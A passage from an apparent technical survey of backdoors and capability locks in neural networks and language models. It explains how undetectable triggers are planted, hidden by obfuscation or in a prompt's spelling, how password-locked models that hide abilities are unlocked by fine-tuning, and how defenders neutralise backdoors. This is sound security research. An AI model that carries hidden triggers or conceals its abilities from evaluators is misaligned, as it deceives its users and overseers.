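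They tested 16 pairs of categories, half of them on ResNet-18 and half on a ViT. The pictures included blood cells, skin lesions, tissue samples and images from CIFAR-10. The trigger moved 85% to 100% of pictures into the target category. In one test, the ViT labelled 97% of melanomas as dermatofibromas, which are harmless skin growths. The backdoor lowered the ViT's overall accuracy by at most three percentage points and ResNet-18's by up to nine.

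The same patterns often worked on networks without the backdoor. Averaged over the 16 pairs, they succeeded 53% of the time on clean networks and 93% on backdoored ones. For one pair of tissue types, the figures were 96% and 100%. The backdoor therefore gives the key-holder a real advantage for some pairs and almost none for others. Eggen and colleagues tuned the patterns to the backdoored networks, so an outsider who tuned one to a clean network would probably succeed more than 53% of the time.

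The claim that these backdoors are undetectable is a conjecture. An inspector has to decide whether the weights came from honest training or from the backdoored version, and nobody can specify the distribution of weights that either one produces. If the weights were otherwise random, the inspector could look for a direction with more variance than chance would explain. But trained weights already have many such directions, because a network stores what it has learned in them, so one more might not stand out.

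The proof that Goldwasser and colleagues gave for random networks does not apply here, because it needs a randomly chosen key. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that a capable inspector could estimate their key. They also assume that the inspector cannot train a clean model for comparison, and they have no rule for how strong the planted signal can be before it becomes easy to find. A full proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights, which does not exist yet.

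For an owner who wants exclusive access, the key is a bigger concern than the missing proof. An outsider with the weights and some pictures of each category could look for the boundaries himself. With ten categories, there are only 90 pairs of starting and target categories. The trigger for each pair is a fixed pattern, so he could also copy it after seeing it used.

The backdoor was fairly hard to remove. Eggen and colleagues tried several defences, stopping each one before it lowered accuracy by more than about five points. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. Limiting the size of extreme weights cut the trigger's success from 88% to 35% in one case, and pruning, which removes weights that clean pictures hardly use, cut it from 98% to 44% in another. In many other cases, these defences made little difference. Eggen and colleagues accept that enough further training would remove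 the backdoor, because that eventually amounts to training a new model.

### Hiding the mechanism by obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but reveals as little as possible about how it works. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. By definition, if two circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

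For example, the circuits "x AND y" and "NOT (NOT x OR NOT y)" give the same output for every input. If someone pads the first with useless gates until it is as large as the second and then obfuscates one of them, nobody can feasibly tell which one they started with.

An honest supplier in this design trains a network, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The conversion rounds the inputs to a fixed number of binary digits, and he can make the resulting error as small as he likes by keeping more digits. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

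The definition does not immediately protect the supplier, because it applies only to circuits that always agree, and the backdoored circuit disagrees with the honest one whenever it receives a trigger. The design avoids this problem by using a pseudorandom generator, a function that turns a short random seed into a number twice as long. No efficient test can tell this number from a truly random one. The supplier chooses a secret seed s\*, and the circuit stores only the generator's output, PRG(s\*). An input can open the backdoor only if it contains a seed that produces the stored number.

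The argument that nobody can detect the backdoor has three steps.

1. Replace the stored number with a truly random number of the same length. No efficient test can notice the difference, because such a test would break the generator.
2. With a 128-bit seed, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. The chance that any seed at all produces the random number is therefore at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Without such a seed, no input can open the backdoor, and the circuit gives the same answers as the honest one.
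3. Since the two circuits now always agree, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.

The generator is secure for almost every randomly chosen seed. An ordinary logic puzzle could not replace it, even if nobody knew a fast way to solve such puzzles in general, because the chosen puzzle might be easy or a tester might already know its answer.

Anyone who learned the seed could reuse it like a password, so the design for classifiers also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input. In the loan example, Snoogle would put the 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of the applicant's photograph. A customer could extract the seed from his own cleaned application, but he could not produce a valid signature for his neighbour's application.

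The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 that this kind of obfuscation is possible under well-studied assumptions, but Choudhary and colleagues still considered it impractical in 2026. The theory guarantees only that the obfuscated network grows no faster than some fixed power of the original's size, which rules out exponential growth but still allows a network far too large to run. It is an open question whether a weaker, less computationally demanding technique would be enough.

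The proof also holds only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models, the condition that Bogdanov and colleagues criticised. The paper's justification is that companies have reasons to do so, since a model's weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data. But a bank can refuse to accept an obfuscated network, even if it cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor. The noised classifier raises the same difficulty, but an honest supplier could easily meet its condition, since adding noise takes seconds and barely affects accuracy.

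### Passwords in the spelling of a prompt

Text prompts lack the many low-order bits that can be changed unnoticed in a photograph, so *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* uses steganography, which hides one message inside another. The paper assumes that a suitable method exists and illustrates the idea with a simple scheme in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and the same word with a common typo stands for 1.

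The language model in this design contains an honest model that normally answers and a malicious one that takes over when the hidden message contains the right seed. Obfuscation hides the switch between them, by the same argument as for classifiers. With the typo method, hiding a 128-bit seed would require 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, so a practical version would need a less conspicuous encoding.

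The version for language models leaves out the signature because it would have to be hidden in the text it signs, and hiding it would change that text. Photographs avoid this problem because the designer can separate the bits that the signature covers from the bits that hold it. The paper leaves a solution for text to future work. Without a signature, an outsider who sees one triggered prompt can decode the seed and reuse it in their own prompt, so the design protects against a level 2 attacker no better than a fixed password would.

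Eggen and colleagues describe an alternative that Draguns and colleagues published in 2024. It builds cryptographic calculations into a language model's weights so that no outsider using an efficient algorithm can trigger the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Such an outsider may still be able to detect the backdoor.

### The designs compared

The table covers the designs described so far. "Unforgeable" refers to an outsider who has not seen any triggers, and "non-replicable" to one who has. The information in each cell comes from the source in the first column unless the cell cites another.

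| Design and source | Undetectable | Unforgeable | Non-replicable | Persistent | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in trigger, Kaneko | No; Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found 36 of 41 | No; Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered triggers from the weights | No; outsiders can learn the rule from examples | Partly; Souly and colleagues saw clean training weaken one | Easy; Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents |
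| Signature verifier, Goldwasser and colleagues | Only to testers with black-box access | Yes | Yes | Yes, against gradient descent | Ngo and colleagues built versions for images |
| Random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues | Yes, even with the weights | No; Bogdanov and colleagues put its strength below 1 | No; one before-and-after pair reveals the key | Yes, if retraining changes only the final weights | Needs an unusual kind of network |
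| Random compressing layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | Yes, up to a proved limit | Yes, for collisions in suitable networks | No; one before-and-after pair reveals the key | Unknown | Small experiments; excludes most classifiers |
| Noised classifier, Choudhary and colleagues | Proved only against a noised copy, for weaker signals than those tested | Unknown | No; the same pattern works on every picture | Varies; 3% to over 99% success after further training | Works on standard image classifiers, often with lower accuracy |
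| Learned direction, Eggen and colleagues | Conjectured | No proof; an outsider can estimate the key | No; each pair of categories has a fixed pattern | Often survives pruning, but not unlimited training | Works on standard image classifiers |
| Obfuscated classifier, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Yes, if honest models are obfuscated too | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Purely theoretical |
| Obfuscated language model, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Yes, if honest models are obfuscated too | Yes | No; one trigger reveals the seed | Unknown | Purely theoretical |
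| Cryptographic circuits in a language model, Draguns and colleagues as described by Eggen and colleagues | Not fully | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

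## Capabilities locked behind a key

A developer can also use a backdoor to decide who gets which abilities. In a capability lock, a model shows certain abilities only to users who present a key. A company might let anyone use its model for everyday writing but reserve advanced virology for vetted researchers, or sell coding help as an extra. The lock fails if an outsider can get the locked ability without the key, however well the owner protects the key.

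### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built capability locks to test whether safety evaluators could find dangerous abilities that a model's training had hidden.

Researchers fine-tuned a capable model on strong answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that did not. In the coding test, the capable model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. The resulting model wrote competent programs for users with the password and poor ones for everyone else.

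The team then tried to unlock the models without the password by fine-tuning them on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. On one task, explaining the faults in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never matched the performance the password unlocked.

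A single training example can unlock a password-locked model that already knows how to program, though it could not teach a model to program. The lock only adds a rule about when to use the ability. A correct answer to a prompt without the password contradicts that rule, and a small change to the weights is enough to undo it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and exhibits it if it performs well on typical prompts. A password lock stops the model from exhibiting a capability that it still possesses in its weights.

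This also explains why unlocking spreads. Fine-tuning on one easily recognised group of problems unlocked other groups, and fine-tuning on one ability unlocked others, even some behind different passwords. If a company sold maths and coding under separate passwords, a customer who unlocked one by fine-tuning could also unlock the other.

The outsider doesn't need perfect examples either. Training the locked model on a weaker model's answers raised it above the weaker model's level, though not to full strength. An outsider who has only poor examples but can recognise good answers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance unless the examples were too poor. The lock is harder to break when the outsider can neither demonstrate the ability nor judge the results, as may happen with abilities beyond any human expert's.

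These attacks require level 4 access or a provider that lets customers fine-tune its model. A longer password or a digital signature would not stop them, because the attacker never presents a key.

### Locks that the provider operates

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) removes the password. The scheme is meant for a chatbot company that sells features such as maths or summarising separately and identifies customers by their accounts. For each feature a customer has not bought, the company attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse that kind of request. The key is an entry in the company's records, so a customer can't extract it from the model, although he could still share his login.

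To make the refusals hard to bypass, the team searched during training for the disturbance inside the network most likely to make it answer, and trained the adapter to refuse anyway. At first, combining several adapters made the model refuse everything, so the team limited their combined strength in each layer.

The main tests of Locket, by He and colleagues, used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models refused every ordinary request for a locked feature, and accuracy on the other features fell by at most 7%. The strongest attacker had a copy of the locked model and could use it to develop prompts that would get past the refusals. The most effective attack program succeeded in 68% to 97% of attempts against a password lock, depending on the model and feature, but in at most 5% against Locket. The researchers counted any reply without a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot"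 as a success, so some successful attacks may have produced useless answers.

Password locks also interfered with one another. A model with both maths and database queries locked still scored 35% on maths without the password, compared with 40% before any locking. Locket kept the score at zero.

(*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a different system that is also called LOCKET. It gives each organisation a secret token that selects which adapter handles a request, and so controls how much private information the model reveals.)

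Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, placed the lock just before the model's last step, where the output layer turns a list of numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every possible next token. Khan's software can scramble this list by reordering the numbers, flipping signs and applying reflections. The pattern depends on a secret held by the server and on a new random number for each request. The software exactly reverses the scrambling for a user with the right key, while anyone else gets meaningless scores.

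In normal operation, though, the server never runs the model for a user without a key. It immediately returns a fixed message that the request is blocked. An ordinary access check therefore keeps these users out. The scrambling is only a second barrier, and its software cut the speed of text generation by about 40%.

Khan tested models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, using keys for three roles: general use, coding and maths. The right key unlocked its role for at least 91% of prompts, and a wrong key did so for at most 10%. The tests of answer quality used only about 20 examples per task. Khan did not test deliberate attacks, and assumed that nobody could remove the software or read the server's secret. An administrator who removed the software would be left with a password-locked model, trained to print the blocked message unless the prompt starts with a key. Fine-tuning could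 probably unlock it.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, try to weaken a model's ability in a hazardous subject instead of training it to refuse. They rewrote 84 of the weight tables in a model with 1.7 billion parameters so that the provider can switch off part of any table without breaking the rest. Each table has ten settings, so there are 10⁸⁴ combinations. A search program chooses combinations, called profiles, to lower accuracy in one hazardous subject while preserving it in others. When a user logs in, a gateway server checks their identity, looks up their profile and applies its settings while the model runs.

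So far the effect is small. On questions the search had not used, the biology profile lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from about 65% to 61%, where guessing would give 25%. The chemistry profile lowered accuracy in chemistry from about 48% to 43%, and the cybersecurity profile raised accuracy in cybersecurity by one point. On the questions used in the search, the chemistry profile had lowered accuracy by 16 points, about three times as much as on the unused questions.

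Combining restrictions can also cause unexpected damage. In a second model, no single profile lowered scores on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and history by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered them by 17.1. Vanagas and colleagues prove that the damage from single profiles sets no useful limit on the damage from combining them, so a provider would have to test every combination it uses. They assume that users can only query the model and do not address prompts designed to get past the restrictions, which they leave to future work.

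### Keys made of weights

Outsiders who have the weights can ignore any check that runs on the provider's server. Two other designs try to keep them out by building the key into the network.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, remove the 5% of a network's units with the largest weights and keep them as the key. Formally, the key is a list of positions and values,

κ = {(i, vᵢ) : i is a protected position}

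AdaLoc locks a model by setting the weights at certain positions to zero, and unlocks it by restoring the original values. It locks the whole model, so a developer cannot use it to sell coding and maths separately. Without the key, the accuracy of an image classifier with 100 categories fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, which is close to guessing.

AdaLoc is meant for models that their owners update often. In earlier designs, an update changed weights throughout the network, so the locked part learned the new task too. With three of these designs, users without the key could reach 76% to 87% accuracy on a 100-category test after one such update. AdaLoc updates only the weights in the key, so everything the model learns goes into the key. Without the key, accuracy on the same test was 1.02%.

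The proof that removing the key disables the model shows only that removing a share α of the weights in each of L layers multiplies an upper limit on the variation in the network's outputs by at most (1 − α)ᴸ. For a share of 5%, this factor is about 0.0004 with 152 layers but 0.54 with 12, so the proof gives little assurance for shallower networks. It also does not show how hard the locked model would be to repair. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to reconstruct the missing weights, but an attacker needs only weights that work about as well as the originals.

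They tested whether an attacker with the locked model and up to 20% of the training data could restore its accuracy by fine-tuning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached at most 26.6%, compared with 91.26% for authorised users. This is weak evidence of security, because an ordinary network trained from scratch on a fifth of CIFAR-10 (10,000 images) would normally do much better than 26.6%. The attack may have been a poor one. For other attacks, such as training a new model to imitate the locked one, they rely on an analysis of an earlier lock.

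*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing all of a model's weights and keeping only their correct arrangement secret. The key is a list of swaps, each exchanging a unit in one layer with a unit of the same type in another. The swaps affect about 5% of the weights. As published, the model has only its public abilities. Applying the swaps rearranges the same weights into a different network with extra abilities.

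Swapping units in an ordinary network ruins it, so the developer has to train the model for both arrangements from the beginning.

1. The developer trains both arrangements on public text. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public one learns to depend less on them.
2. The developer then trains the movable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement and leaves all the others fixed. A penalty discourages changes to the public model's answers.

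The keyed arrangement needs training at only one step in 20 during the first stage, which adds about 5% to the computation. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one. A developer can create several levels of access, each with its own swaps, within the same checkpoint (the saved file of weights). The team built a small model whose three levels added German, then Turkish, then Spanish.

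In a 650-million-parameter model, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish while the public one showed no improvement. In a separate instruction-following test, the keyed arrangement won more than 85% of comparisons judged by another model, and the public one won about 15%. A 180-million-parameter model that had memorised 400 invented biographies recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

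El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the smaller model with full access to its weights. In the first attack, they fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies, without the key. It memorised that half but recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data, and did no better than a model that had never been trained on any biographies.

In the second attack, the team tested how much an outsider gains from part of the key. The full key for this model is about 48,000 bits long, far too long to guess outright. Key length alone doesn't make the lock secure, because an outsider could find the key piece by piece if each correct swap improved the answers a little. People solve substitution ciphers by hand this way, despite about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, because each correct guess makes some of the text readable. When the team applied random portions of the right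 key, accuracy stayed near zero until the portion exceeded 90%. An outsider might get earlier feedback from a finer measure, such as the probability that the model assigns to a correct answer. The attacks that the team has not tried include systematic searches for the swaps.

The third attack used weight size to identify the movable weights. It identified them imperfectly and did not reveal which units to swap. A stronger attack could use such traces to narrow the search.

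All three attacks targeted memorised biographies, which limits what can be concluded from the results. Each biography contains its own invented facts, so knowing half of the biographies does not help to recover the rest. The attack that broke password locks worked on skills such as programming, where one example helps with the next problem. The team did not try that attack on the models that had learned Spanish or how to follow instructions. They offer no cryptographic proof, and their largest model is far smaller than today's leading systems.

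### Checking identity outside the model

A company that runs its model on its own servers can control access without any of these locks. El Feghali and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the public gets a model with sensitive abilities removed or suppressed, and approved users reach other models through a closed service. They cite OpenAI's trusted access for cyber defence and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, both from 2026, when they discuss restricting abilities to authorised users. Vanagas and colleagues add that providers can check a user's identity and set different filters for different customers.

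The main security advantage of hosting a model is that the provider keeps control after granting access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says a developer hosting its own model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, withdraw access or shut down the service. The provider can cancel an approved user's leaked login the same day, but if a customer leaks the key to a tiered model, every downloaded copy will accept it permanently. The key is also easy to share, since even a 100-billion-parameter model's key would take up only about 266 kilobytes.

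Hosting also has security drawbacks. A filter does not remove the model's capabilities, so a prompt that gets past the filter reaches the full model. Users must also send their data to the provider, which may rule out hosting for a hospital or bank that has to keep its records on its own machines. Such a customer can run a locked model itself, though a hosted service is easier to adjust for each user.

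Upkeep depends on how many combinations of features the provider offers. He et al. calculate that selling N features in every combination would take 2ᴺ − 1 separate models, or 15 for four features and 255 for eight, and the provider would have to train, test and maintain each one. But a trusted-access programme with two or three levels needs only two or three versions. He et al. raise the same objection to filters, but it is less convincing there because a provider could build one filter per feature and switch on whichever ones apply to a customer, as Locket does with adapters.

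Each of Locket's adapters is less than 2% of the size of the base model, and attaching one takes about a second at login. A developer can change a customer's rights without retraining, but changing what a tiered model locks requires retraining the model and asking everyone to download the new version. A developer also cannot add this second kind of lock to a model it has already trained.

### When the weights are released or stolen

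When the provider hosts the model, a lock inside it mostly repeats a check that the server has already made, though it may save the cost of running several models. Once someone else has the weights, the developer loses all its controls over that copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out. A lock built into the weights may then be the only technical barrier left. Licence terms are a poor substitute for technical controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

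The table shows how the designs compare for an outsider who has copied the provider's stored weights but has no key.

| Design | What unlocks it | Strongest attack tested | What the outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock, Greenblatt and colleagues | A password in the prompt | Fine-tuning, often with a single example | A locked model that he can unlock by fine-tuning |
| Locket, He and colleagues | The customer's account | Prompts developed on a copy of the locked model | The base model with no lock |
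| K-OTG, Khan | A role key and a server secret | Wrong keys | In effect, a password-locked model |
| Capability-gated model, Vanagas and colleagues | The user's profile | None; only ordinary test questions | The full model |
| AdaLoc, Wang and colleagues | The missing 5% of the network's units | Fine-tuning with up to a fifth of the training data | An unusable model, unless he can repair it |
| Tiered model, El Feghali and colleagues | A secret list of swaps | Fine-tuning on half of the private data, and use of partial keys | The public model, unless he can find the swaps |

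Only AdaLoc and tiered models are meant to withstand someone who holds the weights, and they protect against theft only if the owner keeps the key apart from the weights. A server has to run the unlocked model to serve approved users, so an intruder who copies the server's working memory could take the unlocked model. Wang and colleagues assume that the key is stored in a protected area of the hardware that the attacker cannot break into.

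For a planned release, the developer can instead leave the sensitive ability out of the published model, so that outsiders can't extract it from the file. *Beyond the Binary* recommends releasing models in stages and giving vetted users access to high-risk abilities without sharing the weights. However, approved users then can't run the full model on their own machines, and letting them do so is the main reason to publish a tiered model.

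An outsider can still use his own data to teach a released model an ability that was locked or left out. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tries to make this harder by replacing parts of the network with equivalents that need more memory, more computation and more careful handling during fine-tuning. People can still run and inspect the model as before. The defence is designed for an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The paper also warns that an attacker who inspects the weights can easily reverse simpler defences, which rewrite a network in a different but equivalent form.

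## Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan classifier has a backdoor may still be able to disable any backdoor it has, using a treatment that does little harm if there is none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Where theory suggests that detection is infeasible, as it does for the designs from Choudhary and colleagues and from Bogdanov and colleagues, a customer who wants to keep the model has few other options.

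Neutralisation works the same way whoever owns the backdoor. It can protect the bank from Snoogle, but an administrator at level 4 can also use it to remove a developer's emergency access without knowing how that access works or even whether it exists. The owner of a provably undetectable backdoor therefore cannot be sure that it will still work when needed.

### Averaging over noise

Many triggers depend on exact details of the input. Randomised smoothing blurs those details by running the model on many slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this defence in 2022 for a model h that outputs a score between −1 and 1. The smoothed model is

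h_σ(x) = the average of h(x + t) over random noise t

where the noise in each coordinate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, called the smoothing radius. The bank can only estimate this average. By their formula, about 1,060 runs of the model give an estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 99% probability, however many numbers the input contains. An estimate within 0.01 takes about 106,000 runs.

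They prove two bounds:

- Robustness: |h_σ(x) − h_σ(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖ for any two inputs x and y.
- Accuracy: the average error of h_σ is at most the average error of h plus 2Lσ√d.

Here d is the number of coordinates in the input, and L limits how quickly the true score can change as the input changes. Since e√2 is about 3.84, nobody can turn a score of −1 into +1 without changing the input by more than about half of σ. This holds for every model, even one Snoogle built maliciously. The accuracy bound, however, assumes that the true score changes gradually and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. If the bank doubts these assumptions, it can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly. A larger radius protects against larger changes to the input but also blurs more of what the model has learned.

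### A credit score with a hidden gap

Suppose the classifier's only input is a credit score from 0 to 100. It outputs +1 (approve) for scores of 50 or more and −1 (refuse) for lower ones. Snoogle has added a backdoor that also approves any score between 30.06 and 30.08, so a customer with a score of 30 can change it to 30.07 and get the loan.

The bank smooths the model with σ = 1. When the customer submits 30.07, about 0.8% of the noisy copies land in Snoogle's interval. The average output is about −0.98, so the bank refuses the loan without having found the interval.

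If Snoogle knows the radius in advance, it can make the model approve every score from 18 to 22 and tell the customer to submit 20, a change of ten times σ. About 95% of the noisy copies now stay inside the interval, so the average is about 0.91 and the bank approves the loan.

With a single credit score, this interval covers 4% of possible inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably expose it. If the form has ten numbers, a region four points wide in each covers only about one in 10¹⁴ possible applications. All ten noisy numbers would stay inside that region about 63% of the time, which is still enough for approval.

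The bank could raise σ to 10, which lowers the average at 20 to about −0.68. But an honest applicant with a score of 55 would then get 0.38 instead of almost 1. Snoogle could also use a wider region if it expected the larger radius. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that, in extreme cases, the noise needed to neutralise a backdoor could make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

The signature backdoor can be adapted in the same way. Very little noise defeats its plain form, because one wrong bit invalidates the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it from a damaged copy, would make the backdoor more resistant to noise. For example, Snoogle could store each bit of the signature in the average of 100 of the photograph's colour values. Noise that typically moves each value by 10 moves their average by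 only about 1. Snoogle would also have to sign a coarse version of the application, because noise changes the exact version.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider smoothing a poor defence against a malicious trainer because it relies on the model being right about most inputs close to the one in question. A trainer who has a particular input in mind can corrupt the model's outputs for all the inputs around it with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy.

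### Asking about other inputs instead

An alternative is to query the model on random inputs, far from the one in question, and compute the answer from its responses. This is possible when the true rule has random self-reducibility, meaning its value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs.

Linear rules have this property. Suppose the largest loan a bank should offer, in thousands of pounds, is three times the applicant's income minus twice their debts. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 30 should be offered 60, but Snoogle's model recognises a trigger in the application and answers 500. The bank never asks the model about this application. It picks two others that lie on a straight line with it:

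| Application | Income | Debts | Steps along the line | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own | 40 | 30 | 0 | not asked |
| First random point | 60 | 20 | 2 | 140 |
| Second random point | 70 | 15 | 3 | 180 |

One step along the line adds 40, so the answer at step 0 must be 140 − 2 × 40 = 60. One of the random points might be an input that Snoogle has corrupted, so the bank repeats the calculation with other lines and takes the median answer.

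Each point the bank chooses must look like a random application on its own. Picking points evenly along the line would put too many close to the applicant, where Snoogle may have corrupted everything. In a ball with 20 dimensions, only about one random point in a million lies within half the radius of the centre, whereas half of the points spaced evenly along a radius do. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a sampling method that corrects for this.

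Nearly all random points are far from the applicant, so small errors in the model's answers grow when the bank extends the line back. With n input numbers, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ of the right one only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For example, with five input numbers, guaranteeing an answer to within £1,000 requires a model accurate to within £10 on most inputs. The number of queries does not grow with n, and the method needs no labelled examples.

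Snoogle can still choose where the answer falls within the margin δ. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method uses labelled examples to measure and subtract any bias that Snoogle added. The answers are then right on average, and errors grow as n^0.9 instead of n.

The method also works for rules that are polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line instead of two. But with n inputs, the error can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d, which is about 700,000 for ten inputs and degree 3.

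### What a successful treatment guarantees

A treatment that finds nothing also needs a definition of success that does not mention finding anything. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a mitigator as an efficient procedure that can query the suspect model f and draw random labelled examples from the population distribution D. It is secure, for error limits ε₀ and ε₁, if two conditions hold for every model f whose error is at most ε₀:

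1. The result g has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.
2. The distribution of g is almost the same as an ideal distribution that depends on D but not on f.

The second condition makes the supplier's intentions irrelevant. If an honest supplier and Snoogle both deliver accurate models, treating either one gives the bank practically the same result. Some applicants may still get the wrong answer, since clean models make mistakes too, but Snoogle cannot choose which ones, except within the margin allowed by the definition of "almost the same".

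The method for linear rules is a local mitigator, which produces one clean answer at a time. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct one for rules over yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1. Any such rule is a weighted sum of products of inputs. For example, suppose a bank should approve a loan only if the applicant has a steady job (x₁ = 1) and no past defaults (x₂ = 1). This rule is

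f(x) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

A rule is τ-heavy if every weight in the sum is either zero or at least τ in size, so this one is ½-heavy. A form with 100 questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible products, but the bank can use Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm to find the few with large weights efficiently by querying Snoogle's model. The bank then discards the model and estimates the weights from its own labelled examples.

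Snoogle cannot add a product to the list or hide one without making the model noticeably less accurate. For this rule, the proof holds only if the model is wrong on at most about 0.17% of applications, which the bank can check with a random sample.

### Why the true rule has to be simple

These guarantees make no assumption about the model beyond its measured accuracy. But the bank must have good reason to believe that the right answers, which Snoogle does not control, are close to a linear, polynomial or τ-heavy rule. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known set, which real loan applications are not.

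Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the true rule had no structure at all, knowing the answer for one input wouldn't help predict the answer for any other, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that treating a model would then take at least as much work as learning from scratch. But if the rule is linear with five inputs, the bank could easily fit its own model and wouldn't need Snoogle. The method is most useful for rules that are simple in form but hard to learn from random examples, such as some decision trees. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions in English has a suitable structure, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

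Where the structure does exist, an owner's access is vulnerable too. An administrator could block the developer's signed command by putting a local mitigator between users and the model. This would not require reading the weights, and a stronger signature would not prevent it.

### A game with a random trigger

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. The bank could then reject the application containing the trigger without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor. The paper defines the problem as a game over a class of functions F, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

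1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from F.
2. The game draws a trigger x\* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f at x\* and on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and must say which. He can read the function's full description.

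The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the two functions. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew x\* from the start could choose the original function that outputs 1 at x\*, then make f\* by moving the 1 to another random input. The defender would see an output of 0 on the given input, as he almost always would in the honest case, so he could only guess.

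If the defender has unlimited computing power, his chance of winning depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, and it also determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from F. The best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence is therefore possible when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and in this sense it is as hard as learning.

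The defender wins by learning new functions from the suspect function's answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender uses the suspect function to label about 200,000 random inputs. About 82% of such samples will contain no affected inputs. He learns a function from the sample and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. He repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. According to the proof, he is right at least 99.8% of the time.

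If instead the backdoor may affect one input in 100, the attacker can choose 100 inputs that F can label in every possible way and flip the label of one. The resulting function is also in F, so the defender cannot tell that a label was flipped.

### When the defender has limited time

The voting method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

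The attacker in this proof starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to give each input a random-looking output of 0 or 1. He obfuscates it and presents it as f. To make f\*, he uses a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at x\*. He stores the wrong output for x\* alongside it and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender cannot work out the right output for x\*, and the obfuscation hides the special treatment of x\*, so the defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. This holds even though the backdoor affects a single input and a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Kaneko points out that the attacker has to choose the function directly, which someone who can only poison training data cannot do.

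Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them has to involve a leaf reached only after many tests. The defender counts the tests and rejects the input if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf after 30 or more tests, so false alarms would be rare.

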